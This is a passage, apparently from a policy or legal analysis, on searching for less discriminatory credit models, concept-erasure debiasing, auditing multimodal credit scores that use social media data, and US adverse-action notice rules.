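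In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) conclude from this that lenders should have to look for such models before using a score. They argue that a lender can hardly call its model necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. Plaintiffs are badly placed to do this search themselves, since even Upstart's monitor, which had the company's cooperation, needed most of two years.

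The argument also has some legal support. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), the Fourth Circuit required an employer to show that it had no acceptable alternative, though the Supreme Court later said in *Albemarle* that the plaintiff must prove there is one. In cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the CFPB proposed alternatives that would have cost the lenders interest revenue, which suggests that an alternative can cost the lender some money. The argument is ambitious as a description of current federal law, but New Jersey's rule already works in much the same way for mortgages.

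### How long to search

The easiest way to search for a less discriminatory model is to retrain the same type of model many times with different random samples or starting values. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) did this about four million times on public data, including mortgage records, in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. The disparity often varied by about 20 per cent between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 per cent.

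They also give a rule for when to stop training new models. After 60 models, the next one has a 1 in 61 chance of being the best so far. If a new best model typically narrows the gap by 1 percentage point, the expected gain from training another is only about 0.016 points. The rule uses cautious upper limits for both the chance and the improvement, and the lender stops when their product is no longer worth the cost of training. In every test, the gain per model had fallen to hundredths of a per cent after about 60 models. The rule is a good answer to the complaint that looking for alternatives could go on forever, at least for this kind of search.

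Each model was trained on a sample of 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues expect less variation with the much larger data sets that lenders use. Multimodal models cost more to train. The lender could save money by retraining only the last step of its score, but every candidate model would then share the same learned representation and any proxies in it.

Comparing the outcomes of candidate models doesn't reveal which ones rely on proxies. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that made identical predictions, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. A search based on approval rates would rank them equally.

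### What a search can guarantee

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested whether the gains from retraining persist on new data. They repeatedly drew 100 models from a pool of 10,000, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of records, and tested that model on another set. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100 on census data, where the models predicted who earned more than $50,000. Utility is the share of correct selections minus a weighted share of mistaken ones.

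| Type of model | Change in gap, percentage points | Change in utility | Chosen model was still the best of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% of the time |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new starting values | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |

The random forest improved on both measures, but its gap hardly narrowed. On German Credit, a data set of 1,000 borrowers, the search did not significantly reduce the gap, partly because it was already small. The last column also matters for liability. A lender searching in good faith will often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer, so Laufer and colleagues reasonably argue against treating the rejected model as proof of wrongdoing.

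They also prove that accuracy rarely makes a disparity unavoidable. Suppose the hypothetical lender knew exactly who would repay and approved only those people. If 10 per cent of white applicants and 15 per cent of Black applicants would default, it would approve 90 and 85 per cent respectively. Measure utility as the share of good borrowers approved minus the share of defaulters approved. This lender's utility is 1. The way to close the gap that loses the least utility is to refuse 400 of the 8,900 good borrowers, all white, which lowers utility to 0.955. In principle, a rule with no gap could therefore match any lender whose utility is below 0.955. A score with an AUC of 70 per cent reaches only about 0.29 if the scores of good borrowers and defaulters follow bell curves with equal spread.

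The proof refutes the argument that no fairer rule can exist, but it doesn't help anyone find one, because its rules depend on knowing who will repay. Finding the least discriminatory rule is also computationally intractable in general, although a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a rule that comes very close.

Plaintiffs can too easily find a model that only appears better. A plaintiff with the lender's training data and its later applications could propose a rule that approves everyone in the training data who repaid and everyone in the later applications. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the training data and no disparity on the later applications, but it would be useless for anyone who applies after that. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must ask whether a model can reasonably be expected to work on new people, and that no formula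 can settle this.

### Searching every linear model

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) uses an optimisation program that can rule out a better model, which a random search cannot do. The program searches all linear models (weighted sums of the inputs with a cutoff) for the one with the smallest gap between groups in the share of good borrowers refused. It excludes any model that refuses more good borrowers or approves more defaulters than the lender's own, with a small allowance when the lender's model is not linear.

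They ran 18 audits on three data sets and found an alternative in each audit. On separate test data, the alternative still had a smaller gap in 15 of the 18. The table gives the test results for three of the audits, each of which started from a standard logistic regression.

| Data and groups compared | Gap | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity loans, thin and thick credit files | 10.2 → 2.3 points | 51.2% → 52.1% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
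| German Credit, men and women | 6.9 → 4.7 points | 42.4% → 20.9% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Census income, men and women (high and low earners in place of borrowers) | 4.7 → 4.3 points | 84.1% → 82.8% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The FICO result looks excellent, though the groups are people with and without much credit history, not races or sexes. No lender would accept the German result. In all 12 audits of credit data, the alternative approved a larger share of defaulters on the test data than the original model did. The program enforced its limits only on the data used for the search, and they did not hold for new borrowers. The claim that fairer models are common is therefore better supported than the claim that they perform as well as the originals.

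The program can also prove that no better model exists, which is perhaps more useful to lenders. It found a provably optimal model within an hour in 14 of the 18 audits. But the proof covers only linear models with the same inputs, and the largest data set in the audits had 147 features, while a typical representation contains far more numbers.

### Adjusting a feature

Lenders can also alter a proxy and keep it, as Upstart did by capping measures of time that revealed age. Sharma generalises this. A second model, the adjuster, calculates a correction for each applicant from the other features:

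adjusted feature = original feature + *g*(other features)

Training chooses the adjuster *g* to reduce both the feature's proxy capacity and the size of the corrections. Proxy capacity is measured by the largest share of group members in any range of the feature's values. Small corrections keep the adjusted feature close to the original. The lender needs applicants' race to train the adjuster but not to use it.

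On artificial data, the adjuster cut measured proxy capacity by 35 to 72 per cent, and every flagged feature then passed Sharma's proxy test. Before adjustment, keeping flagged features that strongly predicted the outcome gave an AUC 0.042 to 0.051 higher than removing them. After adjustment, these features kept 68 to 90 per cent of that gain. In census data from California, low education was a proxy for belonging to a small racial category. One version of the adjuster cut the largest group share in that data from 29 to 16 per cent and kept about three quarters of the gain in AUC.

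These results are less impressive than they look, because the adjustment removes no information from the data as a whole. The credit model also receives the other features, so it can in principle calculate *g* and subtract it. If the adjuster adds 3 to a feature because of an applicant's bank balance, a flexible model that receives the balance can learn to subtract the 3. This may partly explain why the adjusted data keep so much of their predictive value.

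Like the proxy test, the method addresses only single features. It helps even less with a learned representation, in which every number may pass the proxy test unadjusted.

### Erasing a concept from a representation

Concept erasure treats the representation as a whole. The earlier version, iterative nullspace projection, comes from *Null It Out* by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020). It has four steps:

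1. Train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the representation *z*. Its weights form a direction *w*.
2. Remove the part of every representation that lies along *w*, by replacing *z* with *z* − (*w·z*/*w·w*)*w*.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, which may find another direction that the first one missed.
4. Repeat until the classifier does no better than guessing.

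For example, if *w* is (0.6, 0.8) and an applicant's representation *z* is (5, 10), then *w·z* is 11. Subtracting 11 times *w* from *z* leaves (−1.6, 1.2). The dot product of *w* and this new representation is zero, as it is for every applicant after the same step, so the first classifier can no longer tell applicants apart.

Each round removes a dimension, and with it whatever else that dimension contained. LEACE, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in 2023, does the job in one calculation. They proved that a linear classifier trained in the usual way can learn nothing about an attribute exactly when the average representation is the same in every group. For two groups, let *δ* be the difference between the averages, *μ* the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. Then

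*z*′ = *z* − *δ* × [*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*z* − *μ*)] / (*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*)

The fraction measures how far an applicant lies in the direction that separates the groups. Its average differs by exactly 1 between the two groups, so subtracting the fraction times *δ* from each applicant's representation makes the group averages equal. Among linear adjustments that achieve this, LEACE changes the representations least on average. Rotating the representation doesn't prevent LEACE from removing a proxy, because the calculation rotates with it.

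The guarantee does not stop a non-linear model from recovering race, as the earlier example of two football clubs and a river shows. If east is coded as 1 and west as −1 for both the club and the home, white applicants have matching values, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and Black applicants have opposite ones. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But a neural network can easily learn to multiply the two values, which gives 1 for every white applicant and −1 for every Black applicant. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a small neural network could often recover gender from word representations after linear classifiers had failed.

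Even a linear score can produce a disparity after erasure. If the lender adds the two numbers and approves everyone who scores 2, it approves half of the white applicants and no Black applicants. Erasure equalises the groups' average scores but not their spread, so a lender would still have to measure approval rates.

Erasure also removes legitimate information that differs on average by race. If posts reveal something about income, and average income differs between groups, erasure removes that difference too. A lender that already has bank data would probably lose little. Labeling applicants by race, which is necessary to calculate the averages, is a bigger obstacle. Labels estimated from names and addresses would leave part of the difference in place.

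### Editing language models

Researchers have applied similar methods inside language models, but the main tests concern hiring and college admissions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested models that screened job candidates. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to be selective, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12 per cent.

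They then found directions inside the models that tracked race and gender, and set each candidate's position along them to a fixed neutral value. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 per cent in every case, and usually below 1 per cent, with little effect on general performance. The mortgage experiments by Bowen and colleagues mostly found bias in the opposite direction to the original bias in these models, so a lender can't assume which group its model favours.

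Nguyen and Tan (2025) had more modest success in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. Google's Gemma 2B model admitted 26 per cent more white than Black applicants to a fictional college, inferring race from their names. Averaging the part of the model that represented race reduced the bias by 37 to 57 per cent. But changing the format of the prompt could change how the model represented race, so an edit fitted to one format might fail on another.

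Names are also easier to target than the posts, friends and pictures in a profile. For text, Sharma suggests using a classifier to flag passages that reveal group membership and another program to rewrite them before the model reads them, for example from dialect into standard English. This is only a proposal, and Sharma notes that there is little evidence on whether such rewriting preserves meaning.

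### The objection to using race in a remedy

Most of these remedies use applicants' race at some stage, and critics can object that this is itself disparate treatment. The objection is strongest when an applicant's own race affects the decision, as it would with separate cutoffs for each race. Lam's method avoids this by scoring everyone as white, but it includes race as an input in training, which Lam concedes Regulation B may not allow. The feature adjuster and concept erasure need race only during development, which Sharma describes as legally unsettled.

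Choosing among finished models is easier to defend. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that a developer who compares models by their effects makes no decision about any individual that depends on race. They distinguish this from *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected admissions policies that gave individual applicants credit for their race. That case also rested partly on the equal protection guarantee, which does not bind private lenders directly. Black and colleagues do accept that training a model to equalise selection rates could raise legal concerns.

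A more awkward precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had done well, and the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had passed. A lender that picks a model before using it takes nothing from anyone who has already qualified. Its position would be weaker if it withdrew approvals after seeing the racial breakdown.

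The distinction between choosing a model and training one also becomes less clear as the search grows. Picking the fairest of three models that engineers built for other reasons is clearly a choice, but picking the fairest of 10,000 random ones comes close to optimising for a racial result, which the program of Gillis, Meursault and Ustun does explicitly. The reply is persuasive for the kind of search that Black and colleagues found at a few lenders, which compared models of nearly equal performance. It is weaker for methods that build the disparity into the training objective, particularly because the 2026 amendment to Regulation B covers proxies meant to advantage a group.

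### Excluding the source

The European Union has avoided this dispute since November 2026 by excluding social networks as a source for credit assessments. Article 18 of Directive 2023/2225 requires creditors to assess consumers using relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. It bars the use of special categories of data, which include race, religion and health, and states that "social networks shall not be considered an external source".

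The wording may leave one gap, because the consumer is a permitted source and a lender might ask applicants for a copy of their own profile. But the information must still concern the applicant's financial circumstances, which would rule out most posts, photographs and friend lists.

Excluding social media data has practical advantages over every other remedy. It removes both simple and complex proxies in a profile, and a supervisor can check compliance without knowing anyone's race or interpreting a model's representation of the data. That suits Europe, where data protection law generally restricts the processing of data on race and religion, so lenders would struggle to run an American disparity test.

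The ban also applies even if a social media score would have narrowed a disparity or helped someone without a credit file. It leaves proxies in the remaining data, such as bank records that can show donations to a mosque or church. American law has no such ban, but a plaintiff could propose the same model without social media data as a less discriminatory alternative. The lender would then have to defend using the profiles on the basis of whatever accuracy they add.

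## A disparate impact audit of a multimodal credit model, step by step

A lender that wants to keep using social media profiles would have to show what each kind of data contributes and whom it excludes. The disparate impact test has three steps, but an audit needs four, because the auditor first has to decide what to test. The hypothetical lender would face the full test if it made home loans, or if it lent in a state with its own effects test.

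### Defining the challenged practice

In the lender's model, encoders turn the posts, the friend network and the photograph into learned representations, and a fusion stage combines these with the bank data to estimate the risk of default. The lender would probably use pretrained text and image encoders, which another company had already trained on large collections of text and pictures, and train only the fusion stage on its own loans.

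A plaintiff could challenge the whole score, one kind of input or a pretrained encoder. To test the whole score, an auditor needs only the decisions and the applicants' race. To test one kind of input, such as photographs, the auditor retrains the fusion stage without it. Blanking out the photographs in the finished model is less reliable, because that model was not trained to score people without them. To test an encoder, the auditor replaces it and keeps the same posts. If two text encoders give equally accurate scores, but the lender approves 57 per cent of Black applicants with one and 60 per cent with the other, the lender could use the same posts with a smaller racial gap in approvals. An audit that only compared the model with and without text would miss this.

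If none of these substitutions isolates the cause of the gap, the plaintiff could still invoke the exception for inseparable elements.

For this step, the lender must produce a working copy of the system as it stood at each decision, along with the cutoff, the data it used and a record of people who abandoned their applications. Most of this is ordinary record-keeping, but the encoder is harder to produce because it may run on a vendor's computers and the vendor may replace it.

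### Adding one input at a time

The auditor next trains four versions of the model, starting with bank data alone. For each version, the auditor finds the cutoff at which 70 per cent of white applicants pass and applies it to everyone. Otherwise, a version's adverse impact ratio could improve just because it approved more people. The figures are invented and assume that the lender knows applicants' race and does not have to estimate it.

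| Inputs | AUC | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank data | 0.700 | 1,160 (58%) | 0.83 |
| Plus text | 0.720 | 1,140 (57%) | 0.81 |
| Plus friend network | 0.725 | 1,100 (55%) | 0.79 |
| Plus photograph | 0.726 | 1,080 (54%) | 0.77 |

Adding text to the model improves accuracy the most, and 20 fewer Black applicants get loans. Adding the friend network improves accuracy a quarter as much as text does, and another 40 Black applicants are denied. Adding the photograph barely improves accuracy, and 20 more are denied.

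Bank data already produces a gap of 12 percentage points, so it is not a neutral baseline either. The Federal Reserve has warned that even rent and employment records can act as proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

The auditor shouldn't make much of the ratio falling below four-fifths when the lender adds the friend network. With 2,000 Black applicants, each ratio has a standard error of about 0.017, so 0.81 and 0.79 are hard to tell apart. Following individual applicants from one version of the model to the next is more informative. Suppose adding the friend network turns 120 Black applicants' approvals into refusals and 80 refusals into approvals. McNemar's test gives a *z* of 40/√200, or 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If adding the photograph reverses 90 approvals and 70 refusals, *z* is 20/√160, or 1.6, and the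 lender would need more applicants to be confident that the photograph widens the gap.

The photograph's benefit is just as uncertain. Even if the lender knew whether each of the 10,000 applicants would have repaid, the standard error of a single AUC would be about 0.009. Comparing two versions of the model on the same applicants cancels most of this error. But if the two estimates had a correlation of 0.98, the difference between them would still have a standard error of about 0.002, twice the photograph's apparent gain.

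### How the order affects the blame

The inputs carry overlapping information, so an input appears to cause more of the fall in approvals when it is added first. To measure the effect of order, the auditor can train models on the four remaining combinations of inputs. Suppose the lender approves 55 per cent of Black applicants when it adds only the network, only the photograph, or both text and the photograph, and 54 per cent when it adds the network and the photograph. The fall from 58 to 54 per cent then divides as follows.

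| Order of addition | Points due to text | Points due to network | Points due to photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, network, photograph | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Network, text, photograph | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Photograph, network, text | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of all six orders | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The photograph accounts for a quarter of the fall if it comes last and three quarters if it comes first, so a lender that reports only one order can choose the one that protects its preferred input. The averages in the bottom row are called Shapley values, after a game theory method for dividing a joint result among contributors. They are a reasonable convention, but no court seems to have adopted them.

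A drop-one test, which removes one input at a time from the full model, would understate the problem. Removing the network or the photograph restores 1 point each, and removing the text restores nothing, so these tests account for only 2 of the 4 points. Testing every combination of the three inputs takes only eight models, so the lender has little excuse not to train them all.

### Proving that each input is necessary

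Differences in AUC are hard to weigh against refused loans, so the lender should convert them into defaults. Suppose, as before, that 1,100 of the 10,000 applicants would default. Suppose also that the lender approves 6,680 people with each version of the model, and that the scores of good borrowers and defaulters follow bell curves with equal spread. With bank data alone, the lender would approve about 455 people who default. Adding text reduces this to about 424, the friend network to 416 and the photograph to 415.

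About 30 fewer bad loans is a real benefit, and the lender could plausibly cite it to defend using text. A reduction of one or two bad loans is a very weak case for business necessity, especially since the gain may not be real.

The lender also has to rule out that a gain comes from race. By the earlier estimate, a feature that revealed only race could raise an AUC of 0.70 by about 0.006. The gains from the network and the photograph are both smaller than that, while the gain from text is more than three times as large. The lender should therefore add race to the test models and check whether each input still improves them. It can do this now, at least for applicants who have stated their race. Repayment data on people it would normally refuse is harder to get, because the lender would have to approve a random sample of them.

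The lender must then check calibration separately for each group. With 300 Black borrowers at a predicted risk of 10 per cent, the standard error of their default rate is 1.7 percentage points, so the lender could easily miss an error of 2 points. The check is practically impossible for Sikh borrowers. Good calibration would not rule out proxy discrimination, because a model that recognises race in photographs can be perfectly calibrated for every race.

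### Searching across encoders, prompts and fusion methods

One of the eight models, which uses bank data and text, is an obvious alternative. Its AUC is 0.8 per cent lower than the full model's, and it approves 60 more Black applicants. A lender that tolerates a 1 per cent loss in AUC would have to consider it seriously. The model might still penalise dialect, though, so the lender would need to check more than its list of inputs.

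Many of the remaining choices concern how the model processes the data. If a language model first summarises an applicant's posts, the wording of its prompt can affect the result. The method of combining inputs can too. In early fusion, the lender joins all the representations and trains one model on them. That model can find complex proxies that span posts and pictures. In late fusion, the lender trains a separate model for each input and adds up the scores. This may lose some accuracy, but the lender can see what each input contributed to a decision.

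A thorough search can take surprisingly little computation. Four text encoders, three prompts, three image encoders or no photograph, the network in or out, and three fusion methods make 288 combinations. Training each 60 times with different random samples gives 17,280 models. But the lender has to run each encoder only once per applicant and can store the results, so only the fusion stage has to be repeated. If training that stage takes a minute, the whole search takes 12 days on one machine. Searching among newly trained encoders would take far more computation, and few lenders could do it.

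With so many candidate models, some will look fairer by luck. The lender should keep some applicants' data out of the search and use it only to test the finalists.

The lender should also decide in advance how much performance it will give up, and by which measure. Black and colleagues found that lenders nearly always decided this case by case. Some used AUC, others accuracy or dollars lost, and others the KS statistic, which is the largest gap between the shares of defaulters and non-defaulters who score below any given cutoff. A lender that chooses the measure afterwards can usually find one that favours its original model. Several interviewees wanted regulators to set a number.

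Dividing the work between teams is another problem, because explaining a complex model to a separate fair lending team takes a long time. Some firms now have one team build the most accurate model it can and only then test it for disparities. That keeps race out of the first stage without requiring a second team to rebuild the model.

The search record should list every candidate, its results and the reason for rejecting it. The record would not be privileged, so if a lender rejected the version with only bank data and text and had no good reason, the record would be evidence against the lender.

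### Encoders from outside vendors

Lending law probably does not cover the company that supplies an encoder, so the lender is responsible for a component it did not build. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which two other banking agencies signed, acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods. It still calls it sound practice to understand the model's design, development data and performance.

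The guidance gives an auditor little leverage. Agencies will not criticise a bank for ignoring it, and it is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, so it might cover an encoder that only produces numbers but not a language model that summarises posts for the same score. It also defines model risk in terms of financial harm, so a profitable but discriminatory score would count as risky mainly because someone might sue.

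In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining banks' use of AI. The framework covers credit decisions but sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Better Markets, an advocacy group, complained that the framework leaves out the fair lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

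A lender can still measure a closed encoder's proxy capacity without the vendor's help, using data from applicants who have stated their race. But the lender can't find out why the encoder represents race as it does, or whether captions on the training pictures named people's religion.

Undisclosed training data can also make an encoder look more useful than it is. Suppose the lender validates its score on loans from 2022, but the encoder's training text runs to 2025. The encoder may have learned that an employer mentioned in applicants' posts went bankrupt in 2023, which nobody could have known when the lender made the loans. The lender can avoid this by validating on loans made after the encoder's training data ends, but it needs the vendor to disclose at least that date.

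### New versions and repeated runs

An audit applies only to the version of the model the auditor tested. When a vendor retrains an encoder, the numbers in each representation can change completely, and the lender has to retrain the fusion stage to match. The new system may be just as accurate overall but reject different applicants.

For example, an update might leave the AUC at 0.726 but reverse 300 of the 10,000 decisions. Among white applicants, 110 lose their approval and 110 gain it, while among Black applicants 60 lose it and 20 gain it. The Black approval rate falls from 54 to 52 per cent and the adverse impact ratio from 0.77 to 0.74, which a lender that monitored only accuracy would not notice.

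The lender can run a fixed set of past applications through each new version of the vendor's encoder and repeat the audit if many decisions change. Its contract also needs to keep the old version available until ECOA's five-year limit for lawsuits has passed, because without that version nobody can reconstruct the score or test an alternative against it. Storing the encoder's representation of every applicant would preserve part of the evidence, but the lender still couldn't test how changing a post or photograph would affect the score.

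Some models also produce different outputs for the same application. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and small differences in how computers do arithmetic can change the output even when that randomness is turned off. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 15 per cent, and an applicant's estimate averages 14.8 per cent but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The lender would refuse this applicant about a third of the time.

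This noise can hide discrimination in a matched-pair test. In the earlier example, the model approved 25 applications only with the white face and 5 only with the Black face, which gave a *z* of 3.7. If random variation adds 10 disagreements in each direction, the counts become 35 and 15 and *z* falls to 2.8. The auditor should submit each application twice without changes to measure the noise, then average several runs of each version. In live decisions, the lender could also average several runs or use an encoder that returns the same numbers every time.

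### Applicants with no profile or photograph

Some applicants have no social media account, and others have one without pictures of themselves. The lender has to replace the missing representation with a substitute, such as a list of zeros or the average of other applicants' representations. The model can then learn that the substitute predicts default. Having no profile may indicate an applicant's age, and having no photograph may indicate a religious objection to posting one.

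A penalty for missing data can produce a disparity even if the model treats every photograph fairly. Suppose 10 per cent of white applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants have no photograph, and the model approves 73 per cent of applicants with a photograph and 43 per cent of those without, regardless of race. Overall, it approves 70 per cent of white applicants and 64 per cent of Black applicants.

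The auditor should therefore report results separately for people with and without each input. The lender could also score anyone with missing data using a model trained without that input, since it already has all eight models. The missing data would then not count as a sign of risk, but applicants with damaging profiles would have a reason to withhold them.

Regulation B complicates the treatment of missing data. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on notices, a lender may refuse an application as incomplete only if it lacks enough data to decide. If it has enough, it cannot give missing information as the reason. The hypothetical lender can decide on bank data alone, so it probably could not give a missing photograph as its reason. But if the missing photograph was what lowered the score, any other reason would be false. The lender might reply that having no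 profile is itself a scored factor, like having no credit file, but it would be safer not to penalise the absence at all.

If the lender cannot decide without a profile, it can send a notice of incompleteness. If the applicant supplies the information in time, the lender must evaluate the application again and, if it refuses credit, send a notice within 30 days, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

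### What an adverse action notice must contain

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Citing internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* notes.

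The commentary applies these rules to credit scores. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal factor. It must disclose the actual factor even if the applicant may not see how that factor, such as "age of automobile", relates to creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how the factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

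Lenders may choose the reasons they give for a refusal in several ways. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. If those people average 30 points for account balances, 25 for overdrafts and 20 for deposits, and a refused applicant has 15, 21 and 19, the shortfalls are 15, 4 and 1, so balances would be the first reason and overdrafts the second.

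The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the company that supplied a consumer report if the report contributed to the refusal, as PYMNTS reports. Where the Act applies to a bought social media score, the applicant would at least learn who produced it. But under the commentary, neither naming a report nor listing the main factors behind a credit score satisfies ECOA's requirement for specific reasons.

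### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to algorithms. In Circular 2022-03, it rejected the excuse that a lender's technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In Circular 2023-03, it said that lenders using AI cannot rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms when none of those reasons fit (CFPB, 2023).

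The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. That removed the agency's official interpretation but not the regulation or its commentary. The 2026 rule on the effects test also left the notice requirement in place. A lender still has to give accurate reasons, and a court could reach the same conclusions as the circulars from the text alone.

It is unclear whether the CFPB has since replaced them. The column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a Circular 2026-03 from May 2026 with much the same content as the first. No CFPB publication seems to confirm that it exists, and Liput may have confused it with Circular 2022-03.

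### Can a lender explain an embedding?

The accepted method for choosing reasons works for named factors but not for a representation. Suppose the difference between a refused applicant's representation and the average for people who just passed is (−6, 2), and the score gives the two numbers weights of 1 and 0. The first number accounts for the whole 6-point shortfall. Rotating the representation and the weights together can change the difference to (−5.2, −3.6) and the weights to 0.6 and 0.8. The shortfall is still 6 points, but the first number now accounts for 3.1 of them and the second for 2.9. Both explanations describe the same decision, and neither would mean anything to the applicant.

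Explaining the decision using the original posts is more promising. The lender can remove one post at a time and rescore the applicant. Suppose the cutoff is 550, the applicant scores 540, and removing a post about a payday loan raises the score to 556. The lender can truthfully say that this post changed the decision. But if two posts mention the loan, removing just one may have no effect because the model can rely on the other, so the lender would have to test groups of posts.

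After finding the post, the lender still has to work out what in it lowered the score. If the applicant wrote it in African American English, the lender could rewrite it in standard English, trying to keep the content the same. If the score then rises by 14 of the 16 points, dialect was the main reason, and a notice giving the payday loan as the reason would be misleading. Explaining the score honestly could therefore reveal a proxy that the lender missed in its variable review. The test is not conclusive, because the rewrite may also change the post's tone or meaning.

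A photograph's effect on the score is harder to explain. Covering part of the picture shows whether that part affected the score, but the result depends on what replaces it, since a grey patch over a face is unlike anything in the model's training data. For the friend network, the lender can identify which connections affected the score, but telling an applicant that a particular friend lowered it could expose that friend's debts.

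A lender could fall back on broad reasons such as "social media posts" or "photograph". With late fusion these might be accurate, and the commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted. But the commentary's example, length of residence, is one measurable fact, while an applicant's posts may contain thousands. "Social media posts" seems too vague to count as specific, though neither the regulation nor the commentary addresses the question directly.

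Asking a language model to explain the refusal is even riskier, because it can produce a plausible reason unrelated to the decision. In the mortgage experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, model-generated explanations included applicants' credit history when the prompt contained none. A lender can check such reasons by changing the factor named in the notice and rescoring the applicant; if the score barely changes, the reason was wrong.

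Current methods can therefore sometimes identify a post that changed a decision, but they cannot reliably turn a whole embedding into a few specific, truthful reasons. A lender could avoid the problem by having a language model extract named facts from the posts, such as a new job or a missed rent payment, and scoring only those facts. The notice could then list what the lender scored, and the applicant could dispute a mistake. The lender would lose whatever accuracy came from the rest of the text, and it would still have to check whether the language model extracts facts equally well from posts in different dialects.
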